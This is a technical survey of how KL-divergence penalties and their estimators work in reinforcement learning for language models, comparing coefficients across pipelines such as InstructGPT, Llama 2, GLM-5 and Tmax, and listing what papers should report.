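The ratio is very sensitive to rare tokens. A limit on the ratio rejects the token in the first row, although the two distributions barely differ, and accepts the one in the last row, although 15% of the probability has moved. Rare tokens may well include the unusual steps that a policy needs to learn from, which is an argument for DPPO's measure.

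Under both limits, a token outside the range contributes nothing to the update, whereas a KL penalty would push its probability back. The limits move with the policy because the sampler regularly receives the latest weights. Like the per-update target in the original PPO paper, they do not cap the total distance from the starting model. A DPPO threshold of 0.1 is therefore not equivalent to a target KL of 0.1 or to any coefficient in earlier pipelines.

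### What stopped the collapses in *Tmax*

The *Tmax* recipe uses a KL coefficient of 0.0, and Ai2's card for one of the released models, *tmax 8b*, lists the same coefficient and DPPO threshold. The team came to this setting after finding that ordinary GRPO was hard to keep stable on long tasks. Even later runs often collapsed after about 300 steps.

Three changes helped. The team computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which greatly reduced the largest disagreements between sampler and trainer for Qwen 3.5 models. They raised the number of attempts per task from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch the same. They also made the simulated computers in which the agent works more reliable, and were surprised to find that this alone could determine whether training collapsed at 300 steps or ran smoothly to 1,000.

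They also tried a KL penalty. According to Lambert, a small one made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they settled on β = 0. He doesn't give the coefficient they tried or the size of either effect. The result makes sense if the collapses began with bad updates from mismatched probabilities and broken environments. Pulling the model towards its initial state would reduce the harm from these updates but also limit the good ones, whereas the three changes prevented some of the bad updates.

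GLM-5's team had a similar problem with the component that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens at each point in a long input. Some fast implementations of this selection could give different results on the same input, so the sampler and the trainer sometimes attended to different text. Performance fell drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning, and the policy's entropy dropped sharply. From the training curves alone, this could have looked like a policy that needed a KL penalty, but a slower implementation that always made the same selection solved the problem.

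The final 9-billion-parameter *Tmax* model also gives some evidence about what training without a penalty does to other abilities.

| Benchmark | Qwen 3.5 9B | After training at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Lite | 49.4% | 65.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 46.2% | 55.3% |
| AIME (competition mathematics, with a terminal) | 72.2% | 93.3% |

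The training set had no competition mathematics, but the model learned to use the terminal to help with it. These benchmarks all test skills that the agent practised, so they give little evidence about writing, conversation or factual knowledge, where a loss of ability would be more likely.

### When a small penalty helped

Four projects compared β = 0 with a small penalty, and three of them preferred the penalty.

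| Work | Task | Penalty | Effect compared with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | spatial questions about visual scenes | 0.0001 or more | prevented collapse |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | small models trained from scratch | 0.04, measured from the sampler | prevented collapse |
| *ReToolSQL* | writing database queries | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | slower loss of entropy, higher final accuracy |
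| *Tmax* | terminal tasks | small, value not given | milder collapse, lower reward |

The visual-spatial result is the most surprising, because at β = 0.0001 a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01 points. The researchers suggest that the need for a penalty may be specific to their type of problem. Another possible explanation is how GRPO behaves when a policy starts to collapse. More and more groups consist entirely of failures and give no reward signal, which leaves only the KL term. However small its coefficient, optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale gradients, can turn that term into a full-sized step back towards the reference. A collapsed policy also diverges much more than a healthy one. At 5 nats per token, a 1,000-token response is 5,000 nats from the reference, which gives a penalty of 0.5 even at this coefficient.

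*Target Policy Optimization* used the same coefficient as DeepSeekMath, 0.04, in its GRPO baseline, but measured the divergence from the snapshot that had generated the current batch, because the models in its controlled experiments had no pretrained version to return to. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks where the only reward came at the end. The researchers explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the data it is learning from while it makes several passes over the same batch. DPPO and the GLM-5 limits serve much the same purpose with a cut-off instead of a coefficient.

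*ReToolSQL* (2026) trained an agent based on Gemma 4 E4B to answer questions by querying databases. With β = 0, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed low, and accuracy levelled off. A second run used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy continued to rise well past the point where the first run had stalled. The penalty served here as a temporary aid to exploration, which is close to its old role as an entropy bonus. The two runs don't establish whether a constant 0.001 would have worked as well, or whether applying the penalty only in the first 40 steps would have been enough.

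A penalty towards the initial model can also help indirectly with the sampler problem. Shah and colleagues found that KL regularisation could stabilise asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from responses written by much older versions of itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and Qwen3-4B on general reasoning. Holding the policy near a fixed point limits how far apart any two of its versions can be, and so limits the mismatch. However, it may also keep the policy from learning as much as it could have.

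### Diversity and forgetting without a penalty

In theory, training with a very small β gives a very different result from training with none. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, model a response as a choice of strategy followed by an answer. Suppose a model initially picks a wrong strategy 60% of the time, one valid strategy 30% of the time and another valid one 10%. As β shrinks towards zero, the fully trained policy drops the wrong strategy and keeps the valid ones in their original 3:1 ratio, using them 75% and 25% of the time. With β at exactly zero, it ends up using only the strategy that began at 30%. This happens because training reinforces a strategy more often when the policy samples it more often, and there is no KL penalty to correct the imbalance.

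This describes training run to convergence. A real run of a few hundred steps stops long before that, so penalty coefficients of 0.0001 and 0 may lead to nearly the same policy if neither run collapses.

Their experiments do show some narrowing after ordinary GRPO training. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics for 200 steps and examined 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 responses to that question. On most benchmarks the trained model did better with one attempt per problem, but the original often solved more problems when both had 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task the original rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The experiments compare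 models before and after training, so they don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward.

Another concern is that a model trained with β = 0 may forget earlier abilities because, as Dymetman points out, the objective makes no reference to the base model. However, Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than models fine-tuned on examples. Among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find those close to the original in KL divergence, because it learns from the model's own responses. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence on the new task, with an R² of 0.96. If this relation holds more widely, developers who set β to 0 still have a reason to record the KL divergence.

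Training a model on its own responses doesn't guarantee that it keeps its other abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO, and on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. In their theory, this depends on which strategies the training favours. The policy may stop using a strategy that a new task needs if that strategy was never rewarded on the training problems, even though the policy's divergence on those problems is modest.

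### Preference rewards and resetting the reference

The case for β = 0 depends on rewards being hard to exploit, so it doesn't necessarily apply to training on human preferences. In that setting, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the reference matters as well as the coefficient. It compared three ways of handling the penalty over several iterations of training against a reward model: a fixed β and reference; a fixed reference with β reduced to β/2, β/3 and so on; and a fixed β with the reference reset to the latest policy at each iteration.

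By the argument in the section on Llama 2, the second and third methods have the same optimal policy at every iteration. In practice, the falling β did notably better than the fixed one, but the resets did better still. The researchers' explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region it had just reached, where the reward model was still reliable, while a weaker KL penalty towards the original model lets the policy move to any region at a similar distance. More training steps between resets gave a better trade-off between divergence and true quality.

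After its reasoning and agent training, GLM-5 went through a stage of general training with rewards that combined fixed rules, reward models and language models acting as judges. Its team says the judges were harder to exploit than the reward models but noisier. They relied on mixing all three kinds of reward, and added answers written by human experts to keep the style from becoming formulaic. The description of this stage doesn't mention a KL penalty.

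The team did find that training on one objective after another eroded what the model had learned earlier, and they added a final stage to recover it. The saved models from the end of the earlier stages served as teachers. For each token that the policy wrote, the code replaced the usual advantage with

ln [ π_teacher(token) / π(token) ]

Averaged over the policy's own choices, this is the negative KL divergence from the teacher, so raising it brings the policy closer to the teacher. The prompts came from the teachers' own training sets, and each needed only one response because responses were compared with the teacher instead of with others in a group. GLM-5 had dropped the KL divergence from its objective in the reasoning stage, but this last stage optimized only that divergence, using models from several earlier stages as references.

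## How far the published numbers can be compared

The nonzero coefficients used with PPO and GRPO run from 0.0001 to about 0.5, a factor of 5,000. Part of that range reflects real differences in how far developers let their models drift. The rest comes from the scale of the reward, the length of the responses, the choice of reference model, the length of the run and the way the code estimates the KL divergence. If a paper gives the figures, readers can correct for reward scale and response length with arithmetic. Correcting for the other differences usually requires a new measurement.

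### Reward scale

β is the amount of reward that the policy gives up per nat of KL divergence, so its meaning depends on the unit of reward. Whitening subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, s. Leaving out the mean, which doesn't affect the policy, the objective becomes

E[r] / s − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Multiplying by s gives E[r] − β · s · KL(π ‖ ρ), so a coefficient of β on whitened rewards is the same as β · s on the raw scale.

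Llama 2's smaller models used a KL coefficient of 0.01 on whitened rewards, and InstructGPT used 0.02 on scores in log-odds. The two penalties match only if the Llama 2 scores had a standard deviation of 2 before whitening. This is possible, since the Pythia reward models described in the section on summarisation had standard deviations of 1.36 and 1.91, which would make 0.01 equivalent to 0.014 or 0.019 on unwhitened scores. The larger Llama 2 models used 0.005, so a match would need a standard deviation of 4. Meta's description of its PPO settings doesn't include the standard deviation.

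Whitening also mixes variation between prompts with variation between responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response. This raises s but doesn't affect the policy, which depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the raw scores have a variance of 4, with 3 from differences between prompts and 1 from differences between responses to the same prompt. After whitening, the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy for normally distributed scores is then 1,250 nats from the reference, a quarter of the 5,000 nats calculated earlier for a standard deviation of 1.

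The comparison also depends on when the code measures s. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model on samples from the reference, which fixes the scale for as long as the reward model stays the same. Code that whitens each new batch changes the scale as the policy changes. If the spread of raw scores falls from 2 to 1 during a run, a constant β of 0.01 on whitened rewards is equivalent to 0.02 on the raw scale at the start and 0.01 at the end.

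GRPO rescales the reward separately for each prompt by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in that prompt's group. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the pass rate is p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

| Pass rate | Standard deviation | β = 0.04 on the raw 0-or-1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.1 | 0.004 |

The penalty is weakest on prompts that the policy almost always passes or almost always fails, which can change where training ends. In the first section's example, a model that starts at 10% accuracy settles at 45% with β = 0.5 and a plain 0-or-1 reward. With GRPO's division, large groups and an exact KL gradient, the policy needs β = 1 to settle at 45%. At β = 0.5 the reward outweighs the penalty at every accuracy from 10% upwards, so the policy keeps moving towards 100%.

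### Response length

Averaging over tokens doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty if the code averages both alike, as GRPO's loss does. It weakens the penalty if the code gives a whole response of T tokens one reward and subtracts β times the mean KL per token, because each nat of KL over the sequence then lowers the reward by β/T instead of β. With β = 0.04 and 500 tokens, a policy 100 nats from the reference loses 0.008 points of reward instead of 4, and the developer would have to raise β to 20 to restore the full penalty.

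Response length affects the comparison even when both projects sum the divergence over tokens, as is usual. InstructGPT used a lower coefficient than OpenAI's 2020 project (0.02 against 0.05), but as the section on assistant models showed, this only partly offset its longer responses. At the same drift per token, a 120-token InstructGPT response received the same total penalty as a 48-token summary in the 2020 project (48 × 0.05/0.02 = 120), and longer responses received a larger one.

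The per-token KL for a batch also depends on whether the code averages within each response first or pools all the tokens. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a KL of 0.1 nats per token, and another has 900 tokens and a KL of 0.01 nats per token. Their sequence KLs are 10 and 9 nats. Averaging the two per-token values gives 0.055 nats per token, while pooling gives 19 nats over 1,000 tokens, or 0.019 nats per token.

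The same choice affects training. Averaging per response gives these two responses equal weight in the update, while pooling tokens gives the long one 90% of the weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, warns that the same recipe gives different results in the open-source libraries TRL, veRL and Open-R1 because their averaging defaults differ. It advises against reporting GRPO results without naming the averaging method.

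### The reference and the sampling temperature

Two projects can measure the same policy from different starting points. If P is the pretrained model and S the supervised one, then

KL(π ‖ P) = KL(π ‖ S) + E[ ln( S(y | x) / P(y | x) ) ]

with the average taken over the policy's own responses. Suppose the pretrained model answers in the format of an assistant 5% of the time, and supervised training changes nothing except that the model always does so. Every response in that format becomes 20 times as probable, so the last term is ln 20, or 3 nats. A policy that keeps to the format and is 10 nats from the supervised model is 13 nats from the pretrained one. Real supervised training changes much more than the format, so nobody can convert one figure into the other without running both reference models on the policy's responses.

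Temperature can also shift the measured KL. Ziegler and colleagues divided the pretrained model's logits, the raw scores that determine token probabilities, by 0.7 for the style tasks and Reddit summaries and by 0.5 for the news summaries, which makes likely tokens more likely. They applied this change to both the reference and the starting policy, so it added nothing to the divergence.

A project that lowered the temperature of the policy but not of the reference model would measure a divergence before any training. Suppose each token is a choice between two options with reference probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.7 they become 88% and 12%, a divergence of 0.022 nats per token, or 0.5 nats over 24 tokens. At 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, a divergence of 0.081 nats per token, or 6 nats over 75 tokens. That is as much as the whole target for the descriptiveness task in 2019.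 The divergence in a real model depends on how spread out its probabilities are at each token.

### When training stops

The inverse-square rule gives the divergence at the end of an infinitely long run. A simple model shows how little β may matter before then. Assume normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a policy that is always the reference weighted by exp(λ · r), with λ growing from zero. Its mean score is λ and its divergence is λ²/2, so the objective is λ − βλ²/2, whose slope is 1 − βλ. If training raises λ in proportion to that slope, then after a time t

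λ = (1 − exp(−βt)) / β

| β | KL at t = 5 (nats) | KL at t = 50 (nats) | KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 169 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 11.9 | 774 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 12.4 | 1,189 | 500,000 |
| 0 | 12.5 | 1,250 | no limit |

Cutting β from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the divergence by about a quarter at t = 5, but 2,500-fold at the optimum. In the short run, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 give similar divergences, and the result depends almost entirely on when training stopped. While the penalty is this weak, the KL grows with the square of the training time. Llama 2's PPO runs lasted from 200 to 400 iterations, so their length alone could make a fourfold difference.

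The same model gives a rough test of whether β or the length of the run determined a published divergence. The penalty cancels a fraction βλ of the reward's effect on the policy, where λ = √(2 · KL). For the 175-billion-parameter WebGPT policy, with β = 0.02 and a KL of about 12 nats, the fraction is 0.02 × 4.9, or 10%. For Anthropic's 2022 assistant, it is at most 1.4%, even at 100 nats. For OpenAI's final 1.3B summarisation policy, it is 30%. These figures assume that scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and they double if it is 0.5. The model also omits the divergence that PPO produces independently of the reward. Still, the estimates suggest that WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant would have drifted about as far with half the coefficient or none, and that a developer reproducing those runs would need to match their length more than their β.

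### Three estimators of one divergence

Training code can use several formulas to estimate the KL divergence from the policy's samples. For one token with probability π under the policy and ρ under the reference, the three common ones are

k1 = ln(π/ρ)

k2 = ½ · [ln(π/ρ)]²

k3 = ρ/π − 1 + ln(π/ρ)

k1 is the plain difference of log-probabilities from the first section. k3 adds a term, ρ/π − 1, that averages zero over the policy's samples but tends to cancel the noise in k1. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with policy probabilities of 60% and 40% and reference probabilities of 30% and 70%.

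| | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Token B | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.560 | 0.157 | 0.190 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.192 |

The true divergence is 0.192 nats. k1 is correct on average, but its value is either 0.69 or −0.56 depending on the token, whereas k3 is nearly correct for either token. k2 is 8% too high on average, and its error can be far larger if the code applies it to a whole response. If scores are normally distributed and the policy is optimal, k2 averages KL + KL²/2, so a policy 10 nats from the reference would be logged as 60.

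A good estimate of the divergence can still be a bad penalty. Code can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, and each placement gives only one part of the gradient (see the section on reasoning models). Tang and Munos (2025) derived the gradients that the estimators produce when code differentiates them in the loss, in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and Shah and colleagues compared both placements for k1 and k3. The next table applies their formulas to the two-token example, with the reference probability of token A fixed at 30%. Each number is the average push on A's log-odds, and a positive number means a push back towards the reference.

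| | Policy gives A 60% | Policy gives A 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of KL(π ‖ ρ) | 0.301 | 0.054 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.301 | 0.054 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.301 | 0.054 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.300 | 0.690 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.001 | −0.636 |

The zeros for k1 in the loss are the case mentioned in the previous section, where a nominal penalty does not constrain the policy at any β. The mistake would not be visible in the logs, because k1 is still an accurate estimate of the divergence.

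GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, which gives almost the same gradient as the exact KL(π ‖ ρ) while the policy and the reference are close. When the policy gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the reference, k3 pulls the policy back about 13 times as strongly as the exact gradient does. This happens because k3's gradient in the loss is that of the opposite divergence, KL(ρ ‖ π). Shah and colleagues call this the "forward" KL and Tang and Munos call it the "reverse" KL, so a paper that gives only the name leaves the direction unclear.

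Tang and Munos regard k3's effect in the loss as an accident. Adding any multiple of the noise-cancelling term ρ/π − 1 leaves the estimate correct on average, but the gradient is proportional to that multiple, so the penalty doubles if the multiple is doubled and disappears if the term is dropped. They treat using k3 in the loss as a bug in the code, although it has a consistent mathematical meaning.

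k3 in the reward is worse than useless in the right-hand column. Token B has a probability of 1% under the policy and 70% under the reference, which makes its k3 about 65. Whenever the policy does produce B, the code subtracts 65β from the reward, and training makes B rarer still. The penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

Because k3 in the loss penalises KL(ρ ‖ π), it leads to a different final policy at the same β. Tang and Munos give the optimum for that objective, in which each response's probability is β · ρ(y) / (c − r(y)), with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the model that starts at 10% accuracy, this gives the accuracy μ as the positive solution of

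μ² − (1 − β) · μ − 0.1 · β = 0

| β | Optimal accuracy with KL(π ‖ ρ) | Optimal accuracy with KL(ρ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.04 | practically 100% | 96% |

No single factor converts one column into the other. GRPO's form is the looser penalty at β = 0.5 and the tighter one at β = 0.04, because KL(ρ ‖ π) rises without limit as the policy's probability of giving the reference's wrong answers approaches zero. The table treats each response as a single choice and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also changes the strength of the penalty relative to the reward.

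In a response of many tokens, one token can lead the policy into text where it diverges further, and a penalty computed token by token in the loss leaves out that later divergence. Suppose one opening word leads to a continuation with 2 nats of divergence and another to a continuation with none. At β = 0.04, an exact penalty would count 0.08 points against the first of these words for its continuation, but the token-level loss includes only the divergence on the word itself. *What Broke & Why* describes k1 in the reward as equivalent to k2 in the loss. They are equivalent for a single choice, as the table shows, but for a long response k2 has the same gradient only if the code applies it to the whole sequence.

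### What the estimators did in training

Tang and Munos first tested the formulas on problems with 100 possible answers, where they could calculate the exact optimum. With k1 in the loss and no reward, the policy drifted further from the reference, because the gradient averages zero and so added only noise. With a reward and k3 in the loss, the policy reached the optimum for KL(ρ ‖ π), as the theory predicts.

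Tang and Munos then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward for matching the correct answer. Whatever the β, the policy diverged most for a given reward when k1 was in the loss. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the exact token-level gradient produced nearly the same curve of reward against KL, and other values of β gave similar results. They think the direction of the divergence hardly mattered because the policy stayed so close to the reference, much like in the 60% column above.

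The difference was clear when the two models were far apart. In that experiment, an 8B model was trained to imitate a 70B one by minimising the divergence alone. The exact token-level gradient steadily reduced KL(π ‖ ρ), while k3 made little progress. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced the divergence even faster.

Shah and colleagues used the same MATH problems but stronger penalties in the Qwen and Llama runs described in the previous section, setting β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reference was the initial model, and responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long. From each response's reward, they subtracted the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so β stayed on the scale of the 0-or-1 reward.

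| Estimator and placement | Result |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | stable; best on the final tests |
| k3 in the loss | stable; lower scores on the final tests |
| k1 in the loss | unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at some values |
| k3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β |

The paper's text describes training Qwen with k1 in the loss at β = 0.1 as stable, but a figure caption describes it as unstable. At β = 0.05, the run matched training with no penalty, as expected if the penalty has no effect. The instabilities show that an ineffective penalty can still harm training, because β multiplies the noise in its gradient even though that gradient averages to zero.

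Of the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, and 6% on mathematics. For Llama, it was 4% on the sciences and 16% on mathematics. Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient.

Their comparison holds β equal, but the same β can restrain the policy more in one arrangement than in the other. Lower coefficients did better with both arrangements, so if k3 in the loss restrained the policy more at 0.05, that alone would have lowered its score. Their measurements are consistent with this, since KL(ρ ‖ π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal divergence and found almost no difference, but they looked only at training performance. A test at equal divergence on held-out subjects would settle whether the direction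 of the gradient or just the strength of the penalty made the difference.

Two further experiments by Shah and colleagues show that the best choice depends on the setting. When Qwen3-4B learned to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, training with no penalty beat every arrangement at β = 0.1. In the asynchronous training described in the previous section, the same model learned arithmetic puzzles from responses 5 to 20 updates old. A penalty with β = 0.005 stabilised this training when k1 was in the reward or k3 was in the loss, but not when k1 was in the loss or k3 was in the reward. A developer who had tried only the last two arrangements would have concluded that a KL penalty doesn't help.

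Applying an estimator to a whole response magnifies these problems. A response that is 10 nats less probable under the policy than under the reference has a k2 of 50 and a k3 of about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared k1, k2 and k3 in the loss for diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. With k1, the estimated divergence fell below zero and the policy drifted without restraint. k3 caused gradient spikes, while training with k2 was stable.

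*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid estimator that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. The logged divergence is accurate, and the penalty's gradient is correct on average, provided the current policy generated the responses. With responses from an older policy, k2's gradient is also biased, though generally less than the other estimators' gradients. Naming one estimator isn't enough to describe this hybrid, because the logged number and the penalty come from different formulas.

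A few lines of configuration often determine which KL estimator is used and where it is applied. To put k1 in the reward, a developer using veRL or SkyRL must select both the estimator and its placement, and one using OpenRLHF must leave the KL loss option off. Tang and Munos name TRL and Ai2's open-instruct among the projects that these pitfalls might affect. The default β of 0.05 in open-instruct therefore may not give the same penalty as the coefficient of 0.05 on the KL term that OpenAI subtracted from its reward in 2020.

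### The main pipelines side by side

| Pipeline | Coefficient or target | Reward scale | Reference | Response length (tokens) | Measured sequence KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | target of 6 or 10 nats | standard deviation 1 on reference samples | model tuned on books, temperature 0.7 | 24 | held near the target |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news | 0.1 | as above | GPT-2, temperature 0.5 | up to 75 | not reported |
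| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | 0.03 | as above | GPT-2, temperature 0.7 | up to 75 | not reported |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 0.05 | log-odds | supervised | up to 48 | 18 (1.3B), 14 (6.7B) |
| WebGPT, 175B | 0.02 | log-odds | supervised | whole browsing episode | about 12 |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | log-odds | supervised | up to 1,000 | not reported |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | 0.001 | log-odds | pretrained, trained to act as if prompted | up to 128 in most runs | typically below 100 |
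| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | whitened log-odds | "original policy" | not given with β | not reported |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | whitened log-odds | "original policy" | not given with β | not reported |
| *Tmax*, 2026 | 0 | passed or failed tests | none in the objective | up to 65,536 per attempt | no penalised KL |

The table omits DPO recipes because their β does not multiply a measured divergence, and the effect of β depends on the learning rate and the preference pairs.

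The four pipelines with rewards in log-odds form the largest comparable group. Their coefficients can be compared directly as penalties per nat. Anthropic's penalty was a twentieth of InstructGPT's, which was two fifths of the one for the 2020 summaries. These ratios don't show how the resulting drift compares, because the runs differed in length, learning rate and much else. They also don't show how penalties on whole responses compare, because for a given drift per token, the total penalty grows with the number of tokens.

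The 2019 coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 are both in standard deviations of reward and can be compared in those terms. Llama 2's 0.01 and 0.005 use a similar unit, but comparing them with the 2019 values is riskier because Meta doesn't say which responses it used to calculate the standard deviation. A comparison with the log-odds group also requires that standard deviation.

Measured divergences are easier to compare than coefficients when the reference models and response lengths are similar. The closest match is between the 2020 policies and Huang and colleagues' later reconstruction with Pythia models. Both trained on Reddit summaries and measured divergence from a supervised model, so the difference between the 14 to 19 nats of the 2020 policies and the 50 and 85 nats of two later runs is meaningful. WebGPT's 12 nats and the 10-nat sentiment target are harder to compare because they cover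 very different amounts of text.

The best comparisons are within a single project. The three 2020 policies trained against the same reward model, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, differed in little else. They also show how β affects KL divergence, but only for that reward model, task and kind of run.

### What a paper would need to report

A reader could convert most coefficients if papers gave the following alongside β:

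- the standard deviation of rewards for responses to the same prompt, and any normalisation or clipping
- the exact reference checkpoint, whether it changes during training, and the sampling temperature
- the average response length, and whether the code adds or averages the KL over tokens
- the estimator, and whether it enters the reward or the loss
- the number of updates, the learning rate and the rule for stopping
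- the final sequence KL, with the prompts and the estimator used to measure it.

The final KL is the most valuable item because it reflects all the others. Dividing it by the average length gives the drift per token, and multiplying it by β gives the total penalty. For a run with β = 0, it is the only one of these numbers that measures drift. *What Broke & Why* similarly recommends recording the estimator and its placement for every run.

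Measuring the final KL takes little work. If scores are normally distributed and the policy is optimal, the k1 estimate for a whole response has a standard deviation of √(2 · KL). At a KL of 20 nats, that is 6.3 nats, so an average over 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.2 nats. InstructGPT generated that many responses in two batches, and any pipeline with a KL penalty in its reward already calculates the log-probabilities required.
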